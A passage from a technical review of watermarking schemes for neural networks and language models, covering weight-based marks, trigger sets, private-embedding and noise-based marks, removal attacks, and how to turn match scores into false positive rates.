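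The earlier SEAL protects adapters, small sets of weights that people share to customise a large model. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, insert a secret fixed matrix C between them, so that during training the layer uses

W + BCA

Training adjusts B and A to work with C, so the method needs no watermark loss. The owner then splits C into two factors, C₁ and C₂, and publishes B′ = BC₁ and A′ = C₂A, which look like an ordinary adapter. The owner keeps B and A private and can use them to reverse the multiplication and recover C from the product B′A′.

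Oh and colleagues test whether the recovered matrix matches C, against the null hypothesis that the two are unrelated. The comparison covers 163,840 numbers, so even a faint resemblance gives a tiny p-value. They could detect C until they had zeroed 99.9% of the adapter's weights, which badly damaged its performance. After four kinds of further fine-tuning, the largest p-value was about 0.000009, below their threshold of 0.0005.

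On commonsense questions, marked adapters performed about as well as ordinary ones, and some did better. But recovering C proves little to a judge, because anyone with the published adapter can invent a different C and A and calculate a B that gives the same product. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend this test only for owners checking a suspect model themselves. For disputes, they also train the adapter to work with a second secret matrix, and require the claimant to show that swapping the two matrices barely changes the adapter's performance.

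### The same function in different coordinates

The match score for Uchida and colleagues' mark measures how many signs agree under one particular key, so it depends on the key as well as the model. Their unmarked network matched 47% of the payload bits, close to the half expected by chance, and a marked network would do no better under an unrelated random key. The score also depends on the order and scale of the network's stored weights, which can change without affecting its outputs.

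In the four-weight example, each entry of w belongs to one output of the previous layer. A thief can swap the first and third outputs of that layer and swap the corresponding weights in the marked layer. The network still computes the same function, but w becomes (0.06, −0.12, 0.50, −0.18). The sums are now −0.86 and +0.64, so the extracted bits are 01 instead of 10. Averaging the filters protects the mark from reordering within its own layer, but not from reordering in the previous layer.

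Rescaling the weights can have a similar effect. In many networks, a unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. The thief can multiply the weights leading into such a unit by ten and divide the weights that use its output by ten, again without changing any of the model's answers. Doing this to the first output reduces the first entry of w from 0.50 to 0.05. Both sums become negative, so the bits read from the layer are 00.

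These changes require no training data and do not reduce the stolen model's accuracy. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model is independent. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* that several schemes, including Uchida and colleagues', cannot effectively withstand published attacks of this kind.

Hidden-state readings have the same weakness. Consistently reordering the entries of the hidden state throughout a model leaves its answers unchanged but moves the directions that Ding's and Dai's teams look for. Neither team includes such reordering among its main attacks. The adapter scheme is partly protected because it reads the product B′A′, which stays the same however it is factored, but reordering the underlying model's hidden state would still change that product.

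*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes schemes that encode a mark by reordering a model's weights and rescaling them in pairs, so that the marked model computes exactly the same function as the original. Guo and colleagues object that a thief can easily erase a mark encoded this way.

Guo and colleagues' own scheme reads the mark from a quantity that such rearrangements don't change. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer compares tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers. Many reorderings and rescalings change both sets but cancel out in the product. The scheme chooses 50 tokens and adjusts a few of the weights that represent each one, so that combining a token's weights with this product under a secret permutation gives a result close to zero. The verifier compares each result with those from random permutations, and can declare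 the mark present if, for example, at least 30 of the 50 rank in the top 20%.

In tests on Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B, the mark was detected in every unaltered copy. After fine-tuning, most positions still ranked in the top 20%. If each position does so independently with probability 0.8, the calculated detection rate is 99.96%. With 100,000 users' keys on file, the calculated chance that at least one wrong key passes is 0.007%.

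The scheme still needs the original model as a reference. Before reading the mark, the verifier puts the suspect model's token weights back in order by comparing them with the original's. The owner must therefore keep a copy of the original that the judge is willing to trust, as in Pagnotta and colleagues' scheme.

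## Marks read from a model's answers

Reordering or rescaling a model's weights can erase a mark read from those weights, but it doesn't change the model's answers. A mark in the answers therefore survives these changes, and the verifier may not need the suspect's weights to read it. Owners have embedded such marks by making a model memorise secret answers, by teaching it a second way of receiving questions, and by slightly biasing its ordinary writing.

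### A hundred abstract images

Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images for their trigger set and gave each a random label, such as "automobile", from the classifier's categories. An abstract image has no correct label, so learning the assigned one conflicts with little else that the model has to learn. Because the labels are random, a thief who discovers some of the image-label pairs cannot work out the rest.

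One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 500 batches of 100. With two triggers added to each batch, the model sees each trigger about ten times per pass. Over the 60 passes of training, it sees each trigger about 600 times and each ordinary photograph 60 times. Adi and colleagues also tried four and eight triggers per batch, but two worked best.

They marked some models from scratch, with the triggers present throughout training, and others only after ordinary training had finished:

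| Image collection | Model | Correct on test images | Prearranged answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7.0% |
| | Marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1.0% |
| | Marked from scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
| | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |

The unmarked models gave the prearranged answers to triggers about as often as guessing would. The result also held on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, where a model trained from scratch with the mark gave every prearranged answer and an unmarked model gave none.

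The table shows no difference between models marked from scratch and models marked after training. A difference appeared only when Adi and colleagues fine-tuned the models, using as much data and as many passes as the original training. They adjusted either the last layer or all the layers, and either kept the last layer's weights or replaced them with random ones. In every case, models marked from scratch kept their prearranged answers at least as well as the others. The largest loss was in a CIFAR-100 model marked after training, when the researchers replaced its last layer and retrained all the layers. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on the triggers from the start builds them into the same internal features it uses for photographs, while a finished network learns them through small adjustments that further training easily undoes.

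This puts a thief at a disadvantage, because a stolen model is already trained. Adi and colleagues took a model trained from scratch with a mark, added 100 new triggers and then fine-tuned it. The model kept its answers to the original triggers but lost many of its answers to the new ones.

Moving a model to a different task damages the watermark more. After such a move, the CIFAR-10 model kept 72% of its prearranged answers, a CIFAR-100 model kept 62%, and an ImageNet model adapted to CIFAR-10 kept only 24%. With 1,000 possible labels, 24% is still far above chance, but Adi and colleagues again had to restore the original output layer to get these answers.

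Distillation can remove most of the mark. In *ComMark*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained students on the answers of models marked with abstract images. On CIFAR-10, a student that learned from the teacher's full probabilities gave 57% of the prearranged answers, and one that saw only the teacher's chosen labels gave 11%. Both were poor copies, with accuracies of 52% and 40% against the teacher's 89%. A better copy, a traffic-sign classifier that learned from labels alone, reached 86% accuracy and gave only 9% of the prearranged answers. Yang and colleagues also object that abstract images are visually obvious. The operator of a traffic-sign service who notices such images can refuse to classify them.

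### Secret prompts with prearranged replies

For a language model, the triggers are secret prompts with prearranged replies, like the developer's ten secret questions. A reply can be several words long, so an unrelated language model is much less likely to match it by chance than an unrelated classifier is to match one label out of ten.

But fixed pairs are easy to spot, because a string of unconnected words stands out from ordinary questions. The operator can block or reword the prompt before it reaches the model. The owner can make the prompt look natural instead, but then ordinary users may trigger the reply by accident. If the reply looks natural as well, the evidence is weaker, since an unrelated model might give the same one.

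Fine-tuning can also erase these pairs, because nothing else the model does depends on them. For example, a model fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative may answer every prompt, including the secret ones, with one of those two words. A thief can also attack the pairs deliberately. A method called MEraser trains the model on prompts with mismatched replies, which breaks learned associations, and then on normal prompt-reply pairs to repair the damage.

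In *SAME*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared five existing ways of planting triggers in Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. Most worked well on most datasets, but some failures were severe. BadEdit, which edits the weights directly, produced the planted reply only 10.87% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. VPI, which trains the model to behave as if a trigger had added a hidden instruction, succeeded 47.5% of the time on a set of harmful requests. Song and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that fixed triggers are unreliable. However, they planted each trigger using the same dataset on which they tested it, so the failures seem to be cases where the trigger was never properly planted. The figures are therefore little evidence of how quickly a working trigger fades.

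### SAME's private vocabulary

Song and colleagues' own scheme, SAME, replaces secret prompts with a secret way of encoding any prompt. A language model looks up each incoming token in a table to get a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and computes with those numbers. In Qwen3-8B, each list has 4,096 entries. SAME adds a second table for the same tokens, with each entry chosen at random from −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The owner keeps this table secret as the key.

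The model then learns to work with both tables. Song and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and ran each instruction through the model once with ordinary embeddings and once with private ones. The target answer was the same both times, and the training loss was the sum of the two errors:

L = L_native + L_private

Training changes the model's weights but not the private table. After ten passes, the model could answer questions it had never seen in training when they were given in private embeddings. When the researchers asked it this way how cats differ from dogs, it replied that cats are more independent and dogs more affectionate.

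The owner can test a suspect model in two ways. The first, fixed verification, resembles an ordinary trigger set. When embedding the watermark, Song and colleagues included 20 questions such as "What is this model's watermark?", with replies containing a special token reserved for the mark. They gave the model these examples only in private embeddings. The score is the share of the 20 questions whose replies contain the special token. In the published examples, the same questions in ordinary embeddings produced unrelated replies, one of which named OpenAI as the model's developer.

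Semantic verification does not require a prearranged reply. The owner writes new questions suited to the suspect model's current task, encodes them with the private table, and checks whether the model still answers sensibly. For multiple-choice tasks, the score is the share of correct answers. For longer replies, the score is BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Here it compares the model's reply to a question encoded with the private table with its reply to the same question in ordinary embeddings.

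Song and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model separately on nine datasets, using only ordinary embeddings. Fixed verification scored 100% after every one. The results of semantic verification were more uneven:

| Task | Guessing | Ordinary embeddings | Private embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 50% | 95.07% | 68.17% |
| News topics (AG News) | 25% | 95.31% | 62.93% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 50% | 88.90% | 56.20% |
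| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 72.89% | 28.02% |

On news topics, the model could clearly interpret much of the private input. On MMLU, it did barely better than guessing, so that score is poor evidence that it could interpret the questions. But guessing may be too strict a baseline, because a model that can't interpret the private embeddings may not produce a valid choice at all. When Song and colleagues gave the private film reviews to an unmarked Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the same task, it scored 0%. It also scored 0% with random tables.

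For longer replies, the BERTScores ranged from 81.62 on mathematics to 93.21 on harmful requests, which the model is supposed to refuse. The scale is compressed, so a drop of five or six points can separate a sensible answer from a useless one. When the researchers scrambled part of the private table in a separate experiment, the score fell from about 88 to 82.7 with 200 of the 4,096 columns scrambled, and to 76.1 with 500. With 200 columns scrambled, a request for a poem about a sunset produced a few lines that kept repeating that roses are red and violets are blue.

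The mark lasted well through ordinary changes. Song and colleagues fine-tuned one model on four tasks in succession, and its answers to private questions did not get substantially worse over the sequence. Further training on human preferences about safety also had little effect. MEraser suppressed the model's ability to answer the private questions, but it damaged ordinary answers too, and both recovered together when the researchers repaired the model. The model probably uses the same knowledge for both kinds of input, which makes it hard for an attacker to harm only one.

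Adversarial training, which trains the model on slightly distorted embeddings, gave a less reassuring result. In the published example, the model could still say how iPhones and Android phones differ when the question used ordinary embeddings, though it became repetitive. It answered the private version of the question with "The sum of the two numbers is 10." One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a thief may be able to damage private answers more than ordinary ones.

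A verifier also needs either the suspect model's weights or an operator willing to let it submit embeddings directly. Commercial services accept text and look up the embeddings themselves, so a customer can't submit private ones. SAME is therefore mainly useful for open-weight models, even though its mark is read from answers.

It also brings back the problem of reordering. If a thief reorders the model's hidden state, the private table's columns no longer match it, and scrambling only 500 of them ruined the output. The owner might recover the order by comparing the suspect's ordinary embeddings with the original's, but Song and colleagues do not report testing this attack.

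SAME also does not detect distillation. Song and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model on the marked model's ordinary answers, then gave the smaller model private input. In one published example, it repeated the same line of Python code over and over. The smaller model had never encountered the private table, so it could not have learned it.

### GaussMark's tilt in ordinary text

The verifier doesn't need special questions if the mark is present in everything the model writes. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, produce such a mark by adding a little random noise to the weights. Embedding takes three steps:

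1. The owner chooses some of the model's weights, θ, usually one large matrix in a single layer.
2. For each chosen weight, the owner draws a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ. The list of these numbers, ξ, is the key.
3. The owner adds ξ to θ and uses or releases the altered model, which generates text in the usual way and at the usual speed.

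To test a text y, the verifier goes back to the original weights. For each weight in θ, the verifier calculates how much a small increase would raise the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to y. These numbers form a list g, called the gradient. The test statistic measures how closely g lines up with the key:

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ|g|)

Here ξ · g is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and |g| is the length of g (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The p-value is

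p = 1 − Φ(ψ)

where Φ(ψ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most ψ.

The null hypothesis is that the text is statistically independent of the key. Under this hypothesis, the direction of g is independent of the Gaussian vector ξ, so the component of ξ along g, divided by σ, follows the standard normal distribution exactly. The p-value is therefore valid whether a person or another model wrote the text, and the verifier doesn't need a set of unwatermarked texts for comparison.

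Text from the marked model tends to score higher because the noise changes what the model writes. For small ξ,

log p_marked(y) − log p_original(y) ≈ ξ · g

so the marked model is slightly more likely to produce texts whose gradients line up with the key.

A calculation with only four weights shows the arithmetic. Let σ = 0.1 and ξ = (0.12, −0.05, 0.08, 0.10):

| Text | Gradient g | ξ · g | ψ | p-value |
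|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1, 2, 1) | 0.67 | 1.73 | 0.042 |
| B | (1, 3, −2, 1) | −0.09 | −0.23 | 0.59 |

Text A is mild evidence of the mark, and text B is not evidence of it. A real model's matrix has tens of millions of weights, which leaves far more room for a consistent tilt that readers don't notice.

Block and colleagues tested GaussMark on Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi3.5-Mini, using 1,000 prompts from news articles. Longer texts were easier to detect. Phi3.5-Mini was the hardest model to mark, probably because its wording is more predictable, which gives the noise fewer choices to influence. Testing 1,000 tokens for the mark took less than a second. The marked models performed about as well as the originals on most benchmarks. The mark remained partly detectable after the researchers translated the text into French and back.

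Block and colleagues call their scheme white-box, but the weights it requires are the owner's original, unmarked ones. The verifier needs only text from the suspect model, which any customer can obtain. A judge who wants to repeat the test needs both the key and the unmarked weights, and a company that keeps its model secret may not want to hand these over.

GaussMark is designed to identify generated text, which Block and colleagues explicitly distinguish from watermarking the model. Its score can still be evidence about a model if the verifier collects the text directly from the suspect's service. The verifier then also knows the questions and can include them when calculating the gradient, though Block and colleagues found that the test works nearly as well without them.

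### Stronger detection at the same quality

More noise makes GaussMark easier to detect, up to a point, but also moves the model further from the original. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, found a better compromise by training the model after adding a small amount of noise. For each text it generates, the model receives a reward equal to GaussMark's ψ, while a penalty keeps its predictions close to good human writing. Block is an author of both papers, so this comparison doesn't come from a rival group.

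Zhao and colleagues generated 200-token texts and set the false positive rate at 1%. The table gives the share of marked texts that each method detected:

| Model and type of text | GaussMark detected | MarkTune detected | Perplexity, GaussMark / MarkTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, news | 78.8% | 96.4% | 5.16 / 5.04 |
| Llama2-7B, news | 71.2% | 98.2% | 6.78 / 6.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, long answers | 73.4% | 94.2% | 2.83 / 2.78 |
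| Llama2-7B, long answers | 62.2% | 93.0% | 8.13 / 8.19 |

Perplexity was almost the same for the two methods, so MarkTune's advantage did not come from making the text worse. However, MarkTune requires a separate round of training, whereas GaussMark only adds numbers to the weights.

Other groups have also improved on GaussMark in more specialised settings. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports better detection, text quality and benchmark accuracy than two adapted versions of GaussMark on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that their scheme detected better than GaussMark at equal quality. Their model fills in the words of a text in any order, so they had to adapt GaussMark's test to it. Their own mark comes from the procedure that chooses the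 words, not from the weights, so a thief who has the weights can switch it off.

A watermark held in the weights can weaken when someone changes the model. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that GaussMark's detection rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 1% false positives, fell from about 89% to about 34% after the model was merged in equal parts with another. Detection fell similarly for three watermarks of other kinds. MarkTune kept substantial detection power through 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, mainly because its initial signal was stronger.

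The tilt can also pass to a student model. When Zhao and colleagues distilled a marked model into an unmarked one, the student kept most of the teacher's detectability. But the student had the same architecture and learned from the teacher's probabilities. A competitor who collects only text through a paid service gets much less information, so this experiment doesn't show that the mark would survive the distillation campaigns American developers complain of.

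An operator who expects a test could have another model paraphrase every answer. After a mild paraphrase of the Qwen3-4B news texts, the detection rate was 43.8% for GaussMark and 85.2% for MarkTune. A heavier paraphrase reduced these rates to 13.8% and 25.4%. However, the operator would have to pay for the paraphrasing and accept any changes it made to the answers.

### How much the verifier has to ask

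All three methods produce a score from the suspect's answers, but the scores measure different things:

| | Trigger set | SAME | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Memorised answers to secret inputs | Ability to use a private input language | Statistical tilt in ordinary text |
| Needed from the suspect | Answers to chosen inputs | Answers to private embeddings, which usually requires the weights | Ordinary text |
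| Needed from the owner | Secret inputs and their answers | Private embedding table | Secret noise and original weights |
| Amount used in the tests above | 100 images | 20 questions for fixed verification | 200 tokens per text |

The amount of evidence needed depends on the false positive rate the judge will accept. If that rate is one in a million and the trigger set has ten equally likely labels, six matches out of six are enough. Identifying a damaged copy takes more triggers because it will miss some of them. Adi and colleagues' adapted CIFAR-10 model, for example, gave 72% of the prearranged answers. For a copy like that, the verifier could use 20 triggers and require 11 matches. The copy would pass 97% of the time, and an unrelated model would pass less than once in a million tries.

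The same calculation doesn't work for SAME's 20 fixed questions, because they all have essentially the same reply. A model that had learned to give the special token in response to any private input would score 20 out of 20, so the matches are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. The randomness is in the private table, so a judge could put the same questions to the suspect model through many random tables and count how often the special token appeared. Song and colleagues used random tables as controls for semantic verification but report no such control for the fixed questions.

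GaussMark needs more text. Its score should grow roughly with the square root of the text's length, so we can extrapolate from Zhao and colleagues' detection rates on news. To detect 95% of unaltered copies at a false positive rate of one in a million, a verifier would need a few long answers, or about 800 to 1,000 tokens for GaussMark and 400 to 500 for MarkTune. These rough estimates assume that scores for marked text vary about as much as scores for unmarked text.

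If the tilt has weakened, the verifier can compensate by collecting more text. By the same reasoning, offsetting the loss of detection after merging would take about three and a half times as much text. The verifier should add up the gradients of all the answers and run a single test, because the p-values of separate answers are not independent. Every test uses the same key, and an unlucky key could raise the scores of many unrelated texts together. With a trigger set, the owner fixes the number of secret questions at embedding, and repeating a question that the model has forgotten adds nothing.

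## Turning a match score into an error rate

Whatever the verification method, a score is high or low only relative to what models that aren't copies get on the same test. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often unmarked classifiers gave the prearranged answers of ten watermarking schemes. On CIFAR-10, the rates ranged from 0% to 18.56%, so a suspect that gave 15% of the answers would look like a copy under some schemes and like any other classifier under another. The baseline also depends on the task. For the scheme with the 18.56% rate, the rate was 1.10% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that also has ten categories.

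The verifier therefore needs the false positive rate for a given score. They can calculate it from an assumption about how innocent models score, or test innocent models and count how many reach that score. The assumption may be wrong, and counting cannot measure very small rates, so a careful evaluation does both.

### Twenty-four bits out of 32

Suppose a payload has n bits, and in an innocent model each bit matches with probability r, independently of the others. Any particular pattern of k matches and n − k misses then has probability r^k × (1 − r)^(n−k). The number of such patterns is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. Adding up every count from m to n gives the binomial tail:

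P(at least m matches) = Σ C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n−k), for k = m, m + 1, …, n

The calculation for nine answers out of ten was a case of this formula, with r = 1/10. Each payload bit is usually treated as a fair coin flip, so r = 1/2. Every pattern of matches and misses is then equally likely, and the sum reduces to counting patterns. Thirty-two bits have 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible patterns, of which 15,033,173 contain at least 24 matches, so the false positive rate at a threshold of 24 is 0.35%.

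| Matches required, out of 32 | Share of bits | False positive rate for fair coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62.5% | 10.8% |
| 24 | 75% | 0.35% |
| 27 | 84.4% | 1 in 17,700 |
| 30 | 93.8% | 1 in 8.1 million |

To set a threshold, the judge chooses an acceptable error rate and then finds the smallest number of matches whose tail probability is below it. For a limit of 1%, that number is 24, since 23 matches give 1.003%.

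### LineageMark and its rivals

LineageMark, in which successive developers each add a payload to a model, uses this threshold of 24 bits out of 32. Zhang and colleagues tested it with wrong keys, which few papers do, and ran the same test on a competing scheme.

A developer's key selects some of the model's weight matrices. Within them, it assigns a group of weights to each payload bit and a coefficient of +1 or −1 to each weight. The sign of the sum of the weights times their coefficients gives the bit. If the sum is not at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero, the developer divides the shortfall equally among the group's editable weights. For a sum of −0.1 that should be positive, the shortfall is 0.6, and 300 editable weights would each move by 0.002. The scheme picks the editable weights much as Ding and colleagues pick directions. The developer embeds every bit in several matrices,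 and the verifier adds their sums and takes the sign of the total.

Zhang and colleagues imitated a chain of four developers. The first marks a language model from the OPT family, and the other three in turn fine-tune all its weights on new data and add their own marks. The experiments used medical, legal and mathematical data and models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. At every stage, the researchers recovered all 32 bits of every LineageMark payload.

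They compared LineageMark with two other schemes that read marks from a language model's weights, ELLMark (2025) and EmMark (2024), the latter by a different Zhang. *EmMark* matches signatures in selected weights of quantized models and reports 100% extraction. On the smallest OPT model, after three rounds of fine-tuning, ELLMark's four marks scored between 47% and 94%. EmMark's newest mark scored 100%, but its older ones scored only 38% to 66%.

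An extraction rate describes only what happens with the right key, so Zhang and colleagues also read the final model with wrong keys. For LineageMark and ELLMark, they drew 50 wrong keys and tested each against all four payloads, for 200 trials per scheme.

| Scheme | Average score, right keys | Average score, wrong keys | Wrong keys accepted at 0.75 | Right keys rejected at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
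| LineageMark | 100% | 40.6% | 1 of 200 | 0 of 4 |
| ELLMark | 80.5% | 76.6% | 176 of 200 | 1 of 4 |
| EmMark | 81.3% | 69.4% | not tested | not tested |

LineageMark's single false positive agrees well with the formula, which predicts 0.7 in 200 trials, but ELLMark's 176 false positives do not fit it. ELLMark's scores average 80.5% with the right keys and 76.6% with wrong ones, so the first figure would look like stronger evidence than it is if reported alone. Raising the threshold would not help much, because the two sets of scores are so close.

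Zhang and colleagues give only average scores for EmMark, and these are uncertain. The right-key average is 65% or 66% in their stage-by-stage results for the same kind of model, not 81%. In the comparison of keys, one wrong key scored 71.9% on a mark for which the right key scored 62.5%.

The false negative rates in the table's last column are much weaker evidence than the false positive rates in the column before it. Each scheme had only four marks to recognise, so one miss moves the measured false negative rate (the share of genuine marks that the test rejects) from 0% to 25%. Zhang and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with their results, of 0% to 49% for LineageMark and 5% to 70% for ELLMark. These intervals overlap too much to establish that LineageMark misses fewer genuine marks. The intervals for false positives are far apart,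 at 0.09% to 2.78% for LineageMark and 82.8% to 91.8% for ELLMark.

### When bits are not fair coins

The formula is very sensitive to r. The table keeps the threshold at 24 of 32 and changes only the probability that an innocent bit matches:

| Probability that each bit matches | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35% |
| 0.60 | 5.7% |
| 0.70 | 34% |
| 0.82 | 89% |

ELLMark's wrong keys passed about as often as they would if each bit matched with probability 0.82.

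Such a bias can arise when the owner does not choose the payload at random. In the standard code for English text, the first of every eight bits is 0, so a payload that spells a company's name contains predictable zeros. If the bits read from an unmarked model also include more 0s than 1s, they will match the payload too often. In an extreme case, a payload with 24 zeros would pass on any model from which the verifier read 32 zeros.

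Bits can also match or miss together. Suppose an owner writes an eight-bit identity four times to fill 32 positions, and an innocent model's reading happens to repeat in the same way. The four copies of each bit then all match or all miss, so six matching bits out of eight are enough to reach 24 matches. Fair coin flips would do this 14.5% of the time, compared with 0.35% for 32 independent flips. Repetition helps repair damage, but the verifier should count eight decisions, one for each identity bit, rather than 32 positions.

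Neither problem arises if the owner chooses each payload bit by a separate fair coin flip and the bits read from the suspect model are independent of those flips. Each payload bit then matches the corresponding bit from the model with probability one half, independently of the others, even if the model's bits are all zeros. Because the randomness comes from the key, the formula is correct without any assumptions about how innocent models behave.

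Something else must explain at least part of ELLMark's result. Only 24 of its 200 wrong-key trials failed, so at least 26 of the 50 wrong keys passed against all four payloads. A single reading is very unlikely to pass against all four if the payloads are unrelated. Even a reading constructed to match all four, by taking the majority value at every position, would match them in only about 69% of positions on average. Either the payloads resembled one another, or a wrong key still recovered part of the right mark. Zhang and colleagues do not trace the cause.

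### Eleven triggers out of 50

The same reasoning works for trigger sets, and Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) checked it by experiment in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. A hyperdimensional classifier is a light, energy-saving model that turns each input into a list of about 10,000 numbers and picks the category whose stored list points in the most similar direction. The researchers marked such classifiers using Adi and colleagues' approach, with 50 artificial inputs that a secret key labels at random.

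With C categories, each trigger has a 1/C chance of matching under the null hypothesis. A classifier may well put all strange inputs into one category, but this does not affect the calculation, because a random label has a 1/C chance of being that category. For ten categories and a 1% limit on the error rate, the formula gives a threshold of 11 matches, with an exact error rate of 0.935%.

Poursiami and colleagues then ran 36,000 negative trials on each of four datasets, testing both unmarked and marked classifiers with trigger sets from unrelated keys:

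| Dataset | Categories | Threshold, out of 50 | Calculated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 11 | 0.935% | 0.925% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 11 | 0.935% | 0.966% |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 26 | 7 | 0.291% | 0.281% |
| UCI-HAR (movement sensors) | 6 | 16 | 0.573% | 0.547% |

On MNIST, the measured rate corresponds to 333 false positives, and the formula predicts 337. At a stricter threshold of 14 matches, the formula predicts about ten, and the trials produced five on MNIST and 15 on Fashion-MNIST. Differences of that size are common with such small counts.

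A check like this justifies using the formula for rates too small to measure. But the trials used many fresh keys on few models, since the researchers trained each type of classifier from only three random starting points. The result therefore describes an average over keys, while an owner has just one key, whose error rate may be higher than average.

*SHIELD* (2026) shows how unlucky a particular choice can be. It describes a watermark for files that store a moving three-dimensional scene as many soft coloured blobs. The owner hides a picture in the blobs' colour values. The verifier recovers the picture and computes its correlation with the original, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated pictures. The threshold for a match is 0.6.

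During recovery, the verifier adds back the hidden picture's average level of red, green and blue. An unmarked file adds nothing else, so the result is a flat block of the picture's average colour, which still correlates with the original if the picture has a strong overall tint. For four of the five pictures tested, the correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, and for the fifth, a grey one, it was undefined. A picture with at least 36% of its variation between the three colour channels would reach 0.6 on every unmarked file, so its false positive rate would be 100% even if the average rate across pictures were low. Screening each picture before registering it as a payload would prevent this.

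### Three ways for an innocent model to score

The tests so far compare watermarks with different kinds of innocent case, and an error rate for one kind does not apply to another.

The easiest test applies the right key to an unmarked model, often the owner's model before marking. It can show that an unmarked model scores above chance, as with the tinted pictures in *SHIELD* or the unmarked Qwen model for which Ding and colleagues found a score of 1.37. It cannot show whether a wrong key would detect another key's mark, because the model has no mark. It is also a poor guide to other developers' models, which may behave differently.

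Testing a marked model with a wrong key exposes confusion between keys, and it revealed ELLMark's fault. It is the right test for LineageMark's purpose, since contributors to the same model need protection against false claims of credit. But a defective verifier that accepted the right key on every model, marked or not, could still get a perfect result. Zhang and colleagues report no trials with the right key on unmarked models, so their 0.5% is not the rate at which LineageMark would falsely flag a competitor's model.

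For an accusation of copying, the closest comparison is to apply the right key to models that other people trained independently for the same task. These models may have learned similar behavior from similar data, and only this test would show that the owner's triggers happen to rely on that behavior. The test provides no information about wrong keys, and it is expensive because each trial needs another trained model.

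A tiny p-value is evidence of copying only if the test's null hypothesis covers independently trained models. In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined dataset inference, a fingerprinting method that tests whether a suspect model treats the owner's private training examples differently from public ones. They split the CIFAR-10 training photographs into two separate halves and fine-tuned a different type of network on each, then trained a third model on a noisy version of one half. No model was a copy of another, yet dataset inference flagged all three as stolen, with p-values between 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻⁴⁸. Zhu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, suggest that the models had learned common features from similar photographs. The p-values were strong evidence that the suspects treated private and public examples differently, but independent training can produce the same difference.

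#### DeepTracer's 20% threshold

DeepTracer is designed to survive distillation, so it builds each trigger from ordinary material, combining four shrunken photographs from different categories into one image. All the triggers share one prearranged label, the category to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability for these images. The owner keeps only triggers that work on both the marked model and a practice copy made by distillation, and that fail on an unmarked model. The 2,000 most reliable triggers form the key.

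Yang and colleagues declare a suspect model stolen if it gives the prearranged label for more than 20% of the triggers. They chose this threshold after evaluating "numerous watermarked and clean models", but do not say how many. The number matters because ten clean models that all stayed below 20% would be compatible with a false positive rate of about 26%, while 1,000 would limit it to about 0.3%.

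The binomial formula cannot give the error rate here, because it assumes independent matches and the 2,000 triggers share a label and a construction. An independent model that happened to assign such composite images to the chosen category would match nearly all of them. The baseline can also vary widely when triggers share a label. In a rival scheme that uses a shared label, unmarked classifiers scored 1.10% on Fashion-MNIST and 18.56% on CIFAR-10, the latter just below 20%.

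DeepTracer's score on unmarked models was 0% on all three datasets in the comparison. This result is less impressive because the owner had already discarded every trigger that worked on an unmarked model. If the comparison reused that model, the score had to be zero. The rate before filtering, 0.07%, is more informative about the triggers, but it does not show how scores vary among models that other people trained.

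The lowest score among distilled copies in the main tests was 31.5%, which is above the threshold. That copy was poor, with 14% accuracy on a 100-category task where the original had 51%. A threshold of 20% therefore separates the models that Yang and colleagues tried, but nobody can yet give its error rate.

#### RandMark's two cut-offs

In *RandMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) try to bound both kinds of error. Their scheme protects visual foundation models, which convert an image into a list of numbers that other software can use for many tasks. The owner trains the model so that a small decoder network can read a 32-bit message from the model's output on each of 1,000 secret images. An image counts as a detection if the decoded message has at most five wrong bits, averaged over several slightly noisy versions of the image.

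Chistyakova and Pautov set the number of permitted errors using the binomial tail, with r estimated from independent models rather than assumed to be 1/2. They then set two cut-offs for the number of images detected. An independent model should exceed 600 with probability at most 10⁻⁴, and a copy should fall below 750 with probability at most 10⁻⁶. A verifier can leave counts between the two cut-offs undecided, which is more honest than forcing a verdict.

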